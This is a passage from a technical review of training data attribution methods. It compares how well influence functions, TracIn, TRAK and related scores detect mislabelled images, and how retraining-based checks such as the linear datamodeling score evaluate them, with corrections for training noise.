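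A larger comparison kept the rates somewhat closer. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, tested 25 detectors on CIFAR-10 with the same nine-layer network throughout. None is an attribution method, but several rank images by training loss or by the margin, the gap between the network's output for the label and its highest output for any other class. Each detector flagged as many images as there were wrong labels, and the table shows the percentage of wrong labels it missed:

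| Detector | Uniform, 20% | Uniform, 50% | Fixed wrong class, 20% | Human, 9% | Human, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the last epoch | 9.0 | 8.5 | 13.3 | 33.9 | 15.8 |
| Margin, averaged over epochs | 7.1 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 23.9 | 13.1 |
| Margin of the averaged probabilities | 7.2 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 23.4 | 12.6 |
| Votes from clustering wrong predictions | 10.5 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 32.5 | 14.7 |

The human error rate of 40% lies between the two uniform rates, and at that rate the best detector missed about twice as many errors as the best detectors did on uniform flips. This is good evidence that human errors are harder to find than uniform flips on the same images. The jump to 23% at the lowest rate is harder to interpret, because rare errors are harder to find whatever their source.

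Mistakes in CIFAR-10's original labels also inflate the misses. If the workers were right about all 240 images where they unanimously contradicted CIFAR-10, the majority-vote record would list 240 correct labels as wrong. A good detector would not flag those labels, which would add about five percentage points to its miss rate.

The top of the ranking in this benchmark was fairly stable. The margin of the averaged probabilities ranked second on both sets with uniform label flips and first on both sets with human labels. The order further down was less stable. The clustering method ranked first of 25 when all mislabeled images from a class received the same wrong label, but 13th on the human labels with 9% errors.

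Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, compared attribution methods on CIFAR-10N. Their main comparison uses only human labels, so it ranks the methods on human errors but does not show whether injected flips would give the same ranking. On labels from single workers, TracIn had an AUROC of 0.62, the standard influence function 0.60, and their new method 0.97.

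TracIn was the best detector of human errors in one paper and close to chance in another. Srikanth and colleagues used it to measure each training image's effect on itself, starting from a strong pre-trained network. Ye and colleagues used it to measure each training image's effect on a clean validation set, after the network had converged on the noisy labels. Such differences in how TracIn is applied can matter more than whether the errors are natural or injected.

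The new method first tunes the network on the clean validation set, looking for a flat region where small changes in the parameters barely raise the loss. It then gives each training image the score

$$g^{\top} H_{\text{val}}^{-1}\, g,$$

where $g$ is the image's gradient and $H_{\text{val}}$ is the curvature of the loss on the validation set. This has the same form as self-influence. It is always positive, so it cannot tell a helpful image from a harmful one. A network tuned on clean labels should also give most wrong labels a high loss, and it would be useful to know whether ranking by loss on that network does just as well.

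Two other benchmarks are less directly relevant. George and colleagues used 19 text and tabular datasets whose labels come from imperfect rules. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025), which reuses these datasets, gives the example of a rule that labels a film review positive if it contains the word "pleasant". George and colleagues warn that relying on injected errors alone could lead to wrong conclusions, and they call uniform noise simpler to deal with than real noise. When they relabelled the 10% of examples that each detector rated least trustworthy, a method called AGRA did consistently well. That ranking covers only rule-made errors, so it cannot show whether the detectors would rank in the same order on injected ones. They tested uniform noise separately at 30%, while the rules got between 3% and 50% of the labels wrong, so comparing the two would also require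 accounting for the error rate.

*AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) provides a benchmark that can be used for the comparison, with 17 datasets (including CIFAR-10N), seven ways of injecting noise and four detectors. The benchmark can test whether a ranking holds, but its design is not evidence that it does. The paper also shows existing label errors in several of the datasets, so any flips injected there add to unrecorded errors.

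### Realistic noise and difficult data

A method can do worse on real data because the errors are natural or because the images are hard. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* is easy to misread on this point. Its influence scores separated flipped labels from correct ones almost perfectly on MNIST fours and nines, but much less well on chest X-rays.

But the X-ray errors were no more natural than the MNIST ones. The experimenters took scans labelled as showing pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and flipped 20% of those labels at random. They had done the same to the nines. Several other things changed:

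- **The network.** MNIST had three convolutional layers and the X-rays a pre-trained 18-layer network with 11 million parameters. The experimenters also chose the MNIST network because flipped labels affected it most clearly.
- **The curvature.** For MNIST they approximated the Hessian of the whole network by its diagonal. For the X-rays they computed the full Hessian, but only for the last layer.
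- **The existing labels.** The X-rays come from CheXpert, whose training labels, as Srikanth and colleagues explain, come from software that reads radiologists' reports. The "correct" labels therefore include an unknown number of errors, and a method that found them would have looked worse.

The result suggests that a high score on MNIST does not carry over to difficult images, even with the same kind of artificial error, but it is not evidence about natural errors.

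The experiment by Wei and colleagues does the reverse, keeping the images, the network and the class-to-class error rates the same and changing only which images get the wrong labels. Running attribution methods on both versions would show how much worse they perform when the errors are natural. This comparison would be easy to set up, since CIFAR-10N is free to download and the injected version takes a few lines of code.

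### The case for injected noise

Human errors are harder to control than injected ones. CIFAR-10N offers error rates of 9%, about 18% and 40%, and an experimenter who wants 1% or 25% has to select from the errors, which makes them less natural. A script can produce errors at any rate. It can also produce a new set with every random seed, so the experimenter can check whether a method's good result was due to chance, whereas CIFAR-10N has only three single-worker versions.

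The record of injected errors is also far more exact. It misses perhaps a few hundred errors that were already in the dataset, while a record of natural errors depends on people's judgement of images that people find confusing. Better records of natural errors cost money, though not always much. At three cents for ten images, the base pay for all of CIFAR-10N comes to about $450, before bonuses, but Jiang and colleagues needed about 800,000 judgements.

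Newer designs are meant to keep these advantages while making the errors more realistic. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses image corruptions of varying severity to produce wrong labels that depend on the image, and compares the results with how human annotators disagree.

*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) uses a trained classifier's confusion matrix to choose wrong labels, at noise rates from 10% to 50%. The probability of each wrong class is proportional to $e^{T}$, where $T$ is its entry in the matrix, so the noise depends heavily on the scale of the entries. If they are rates, a confusion of 0.10 is only 1.09 times as likely as one of 0.01, and the noise is almost uniform. If they are counts of 100 and 10, nearly every flip goes to the class with 100. Either way, the errors depend only on the class, so a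 sharp picture of a cat is as likely to be mislabeled as a blurred one.

Finding uniform flips is still a useful minimum requirement. They are usually the easiest errors to find, and a label-cleaning method that misses them when 10% of labels are flipped will probably miss subtler errors too. But the flip rate has to be realistic, since confident learning did badly with 60% uniform flips and quite well with 17% human errors. When the goal is to identify the causes of failures, the flips must also have caused some of those failures.

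## Retraining as an independent check

Retraining measures the effects of training images by changing the training set, training the model again and recording how its outputs change. It requires no planted errors or corruption record, so it also works on ordinary data. Removal tests on failure sets retrain without the images at the top of one ranking, while the linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses models retrained on random subsets of the whole training set.

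### How LDS works

Take one test image, such as a misread 7, and an attribution method that gives each training image $i$ a score $\tau_i$ for its effect on the classifier's output for that test image. The output is often the log-odds of the correct class. The calculation, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* sets it out, goes as follows:

1. Draw $M$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training set, usually half of it each time.
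2. Train a new classifier on each subset and record its output for the test image.
3. For each subset, add up the scores of the images it contains, $g_j = \sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i$. This is the method's prediction for that subset.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by measured output, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of ranks.
5. Do the same for other test images and average the results. This takes no further training, because the same $M$ classifiers serve every test image.

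Here is an example with four subsets:

| Subset | Predicted sum | Measured output | Predicted rank | Measured rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2.9 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 3.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 3.0 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The squared differences $d^2$ add up to 2, so the rank correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{M(M^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times 15} = 0.8.$$

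The method scored 0.8 instead of 1 because it ranked A above D. But the measured outputs of A and D differ by only 0.1, and another round of training might easily have reversed their order, which would have raised the score to 1.

LDS uses only ranks, so doubling every $\tau_i$ or adding the same constant to each doesn't change it. The constant has no effect because all the subsets are the same size, so every sum moves by the same amount. LDS can therefore support the claim that one image is more harmful than another, but not the claim that either is harmful.

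LDS takes much less computation than checking single images. For each of two MNIST classifiers with 5,000 training images, *dattri* provides 5,000 models for leave-one-out checks but uses only 50 models to calculate LDS. Some experiments use far more. *Daunce* (2025), for example, uses 2,000 random halves of the training data.

Random subsets also reveal joint causes that leave-one-out misses, such as the four mislabelled neighbours in the earlier nearest-neighbour example. With a random half of the training set, the classifier misreads the test 7 when at least three of the four are present. The chance of an error is 1/2 if a given neighbour is present and 1/8 if it is absent. The difference of 3/8 equals the size of that neighbour's Banzhaf value. A method that gave each of the four a score of −1 and every other image zero would have an LDS of about 0.84. The LDS is below 1 because the prediction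 is either right or wrong, and a sum of scores cannot fully reproduce that.

Large groups of images are harder to test with LDS. If a training set contains 200 mislabelled images, a random half contains about 100 of them, give or take 7. LDS therefore measures the effect of small changes in that number, while a removal test can measure the effect of removing all 200.

### Random variation between training runs

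A retrained network differs from the original partly because its training data changed and partly because training is random. To compare these two sources of variation, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) trained small convolutional networks on 150 images from three MNIST classes and on 500 CIFAR-10 images, and measured the leave-one-out effect of every training image on every test image. For each full training set and each version with one image removed, they used 50 models, taking the last five checkpoints from each of ten training runs.

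They then tested whether each effect was distinguishable from zero. The table gives the average p-value, which estimates how often chance alone would produce an effect at least that large:

| Training set | Runs differ in initial parameters | Runs differ only in batch order |
|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST images | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 500 CIFAR-10 images | 0.69 | 0.49 |

If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average of about 0.5. The CIFAR-10 results therefore show no consistent effect for a typical pair of images. On MNIST, the effects were fairly consistent when every run started from the same parameters, but much less consistent when the starting parameters differed.

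Using a larger model or a larger dataset did not help. A vision transformer trained on the same number of MNIST images had an average p-value of 0.79 even when only the batch order varied. For a small network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images, the average over a sample of 1,000 pairs was 0.76, presumably because one image among 60,000 has very little effect.

The averages do not describe every pair. Every experiment with a convolutional network included some pairs with a stable effect, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend evaluating attribution methods on those pairs.

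Training randomness affects flipped-label tests too. Nguyen and colleagues ranked the training images by self-influence separately for each of 50 sampled models, and their detection results varied widely. Some of the spread comes from having only 15 flipped labels in MNIST and 50 in CIFAR-10, since finding one more of the 15 MNIST flips raises recall by almost seven percentage points.

### What averaging repairs

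Averaging over independent runs reduces the random part of a measured effect and leaves the consistent part, but the improvement is slow. Suppose removing a flipped 7 lowers the loss on a test image by 0.01 on average, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100 runs on the full training set and 100 without the flipped 7, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.014, which is still larger than the effect.

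Averaging the attribution scores helps in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues ranked the images by their mean self-influence over the 50 models, which gives a single detection curve instead of a wide range of curves.

But averaging can't correct a method that estimates the wrong thing. In the main MNIST comparison, none of the methods' average scores correlated with the average leave-one-out effects. The scores agreed better with the effect of taking one more training step on an image. That step is a small local change, whereas retraining without the image can change the whole course of training. A stable score also isn't necessarily accurate. GradCos had an average p-value of 0.003 on the 150 MNIST images, compared with 0.33 for the leave-one-out effects it was supposed to estimate.

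Averaging also changes the question from why this classifier misread a 7 to how the training images affect classifiers trained in this way. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* points out that LDS evaluates attributions for a model configuration and training algorithm, not for one trained model. In its experiments on a nine-layer network that separates cats from dogs, TRAK scores had an LDS of 0.324 whether they came from a network of the same design or a wider version. Scores from an 18-layer network had an LDS of only 0.099. In a test on text, scores from a language model that had not yet trained on the data did slightly better than scores from the fine-tuned model, 0.18 against 0.16. Scores can evidently do well on LDS without containing any information about a particular finished model.

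Two other measured references stay closer to one model:

- **Removal within a fixed run.** Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, keep the initial parameters and the order of the batches fixed and delete an image from one training step. Two identical images can then have different effects if they come up at different times, while an influence function must give them the same score.
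- **Further training.** Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, continue training the finished model with and without an image, take the difference and average it over random orders. Simple products of gradients sometimes predicted this difference well at first, but got worse as training continued. Influence functions were steadier, though never as accurate as the gradient products at their best.

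Further training is suited to explaining the errors of a classifier already in use. But it measures the classifier's current sensitivity to an image, which may be low even if the image harmed the classifier early in training.

### Correcting LDS for noise

Randomness in training adds noise to LDS, as it does to leave-one-out, but the problem is smaller because replacing half the training set changes the outputs much more than removing one image. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured the remaining noise by training a nine-layer network 40 times on each of 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, or 12,000 times in total.

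For the median test image, the variance between runs on the same subset was 3.43 times the variance between subsets. If $\lambda$ is this ratio and $R$ is the number of runs averaged for each subset, the expected correlation is

$$\text{measured correlation} = \frac{\text{correlation without training noise}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

With $\lambda = 3.43$, a method whose predictions would have a correlation of 0.50 with noise-free outputs gets the following scores:

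| Runs per subset | Measured correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.46 |

Methods tested against the same retrained networks all lose roughly the same proportion of their LDS, so their ranking should not change. Comparing LDS values from different papers is riskier, because averaging more runs alone can make a method look almost twice as good. The problem is worse for this image classifier than for the two fine-tuned language models in the same paper, where the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39.

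The usual remedy is to average more runs per subset, but with a fixed budget that leaves fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues instead train at least twice on each subset, estimate the noise variance from the disagreement between runs, and subtract it from the variance of the measured outputs before recalculating the correlation. In the example with two runs per subset, this would correct the measured 0.30 to about 0.50. With their correction, two runs per subset reproduced the standard five-run LDS at the same accuracy with only a half to a fifth as many training runs. The formula applies to ordinary correlation, and converting the result to rank correlation assumes that predictions and outputs are roughly normally distributed. In 220 settings, the conversion was off by less than 0.006.

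A small number of subsets adds a separate bias. For positive correlations, the rank correlation from a few subsets is typically too low on average, and averaging over thousands of test images does not remove the bias. The correction uses Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of subsets that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders:

$$\rho_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(M+1)\,\rho - 3\tau}{M-2}.$$

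In the worked example, five of the six pairs agree, so $\tau$ is 4/6. The corrected value is $(5 \times 0.8 - 3 \times 0.667)/2 = 1$. This value is unreliable for one test image and four subsets, because the correction is right only on average. Over 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images, however, the corrected score from four subsets had a typical error of 3.2% relative to the score from all 300. With 32 subsets, the corrected score was as accurate as the ordinary one with 96. The correction reduces the number of subsets needed, but each output was an average of 40 runs, so even four subsets required 160 trained networks.

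### Recorded origin and measured effect

LDS does not use the corruption record. An experimenter can also keep the record and test it against retraining, as Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) did in *From Behavior to Provenance* for models that predict from tables of data. Their results are not direct evidence about image classifiers, but the method can be used there too.

Bouadi and colleagues trained a small model on 5,000 synthetic prediction tasks. The generator that made the tasks recorded how it made each one, including whether it had added a shortcut. They kept a task's attribution score separate from its recorded origin and from the measured effect of removing tasks and retraining from scratch. They explicitly say that the recorded origin is not causal ground truth.

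To separate origin from effect, they compared shortcut tasks only with each other. They removed the highest-ranked shortcut tasks in one experiment and the same number of randomly chosen ones in another. Both groups have the same recorded origin, so if removing the first group has a larger effect, the ranking contains information that the record lacks.

| Method | Shortcut tasks in the top 5%, relative to chance | Extra fall in AUROC from removing top-ranked instead of random shortcut tasks |
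|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1.60 times | 0.030 |
| TracIn | 1.81 times | 0.023 |
| TRAK | 1.10 times | 0.008 |
| Similarity of representations | 1.00 times | −0.002 |

TracIn was best at finding tasks with the right recorded origin, but removing the tasks picked by the influence function had the largest effect. This reversal is modest, since the two methods' effects differ by 0.007, and in a related experiment the effect of removing random tasks had a standard deviation of 0.004 over only four runs. The bottom two methods ranked in the same order on both measures.

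The same comparison would be easy to run on MNIST. After flipping 600 labels, an experimenter could delete the 200 flipped images that a method ranks highest, retrain, and compare the failures this repairs with those repaired by deleting 200 flipped images chosen at random. A method that only detects wrong labels would do no better than random deletion, because every deleted image is mislabelled in both cases.

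### Whether the best detectors also lead on LDS

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* warns that tests tied to one application, such as detecting noisy labels, give only a partial picture of a method's quality. The 2024 benchmark in *dattri* allows a rough check, since it includes both tests. It grades each method by how far its results exceed chance:

| Method | LDS, linear model | Flipped labels, linear model | LDS, neural networks | Flipped labels, neural networks |
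|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | much better | much better | much better | much better |
| Influence function, two iterative versions | much better | much better | better | better |
| Influence function, faster Arnoldi version | better | much better | chance | better |
| TracIn | better | much better | better | better |
| Representer points | better | much better | chance | better |
| GradCos | better | chance | better | chance |

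TRAK led on both tests for neural networks, but the other methods ranked differently on the two. Representer points and the Arnoldi version could find flipped labels in networks but had an LDS close to chance, while GradCos had an LDS clearly above chance but could not find flipped labels.

These grades are coarse, and the two tests aren't perfectly matched. The linear model and one of the networks used MNIST for both, but the larger image network used only cats and dogs for LDS and all ten CIFAR-10 classes for flipped labels. The LDS grade for networks also includes models that generate music and text. Each result is the best from a search over settings, and TRAK could combine up to 50 models.

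More recent evidence on the same data is limited. Both measures gave the same broad grouping in the 2025 tests on untrained MNIST models. In *quanda*, Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) classify LDS as a ground-truth measure and wrong-label detection as a downstream task. Their demonstration on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, covers wrong labels and shortcuts but not LDS, so it can't show whether LDS and wrong-label detection agree.

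Detection can also involve choices that have no counterpart in LDS. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) divides each self-influence score by the sum of the top-ranked scores. It uses the top 10 for a convolutional network and the top 100 for a vision transformer because those values worked best for finding wrong labels. Someone with real data would have no record of wrong labels to guide that choice.

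Most of the disagreements make sense once it is clear which effect each test measures:

| Test | Effect it checks |
|---|---|
| Flipped labels, ranked by self-influence | One training image on itself |
| Leave-one-out correlation | One training image on a given output |
| LDS | A random subset of the training set on a given output |
| Removal test | The top-ranked group on the failures |

GradCos must fail the self-influence test. It scores two images by the cosine of the angle between their gradients, and the angle between a gradient and itself is always zero, so every training image scores 1. It can still give useful information when comparing different images. Representer points, by contrast, capture the gap between prediction and label, which reveals most flipped labels, but they use only the last layer and may miss how retraining changes the rest of the network.

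In *dattri*, no method's leave-one-out correlation on the MNIST network was better than chance, even though most of the methods could find flipped labels there. This is weak evidence against the methods, because the benchmark trained only one network for each removed image, and Nguyen and colleagues had shown that a single run is a poor measure of such small effects.

A method can have a good LDS and still miss the main causes of a failure. Suppose ten of 5,000 training images each have ten times the effect of an ordinary image on one misread 7, and the ordinary images are evenly split between helpful and harmful. If the effects simply add up, the ten account for only about a sixth of the variation in the model's output when it is retrained on random halves of the training set, because there are so many ordinary images. A method that scored every ordinary image perfectly but gave the ten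 a score of zero would therefore have an LDS of about 0.9. Scoring only the ten perfectly and giving every other image zero would produce an LDS of about 0.4, although those scores would be more useful for deciding which images to inspect or delete.
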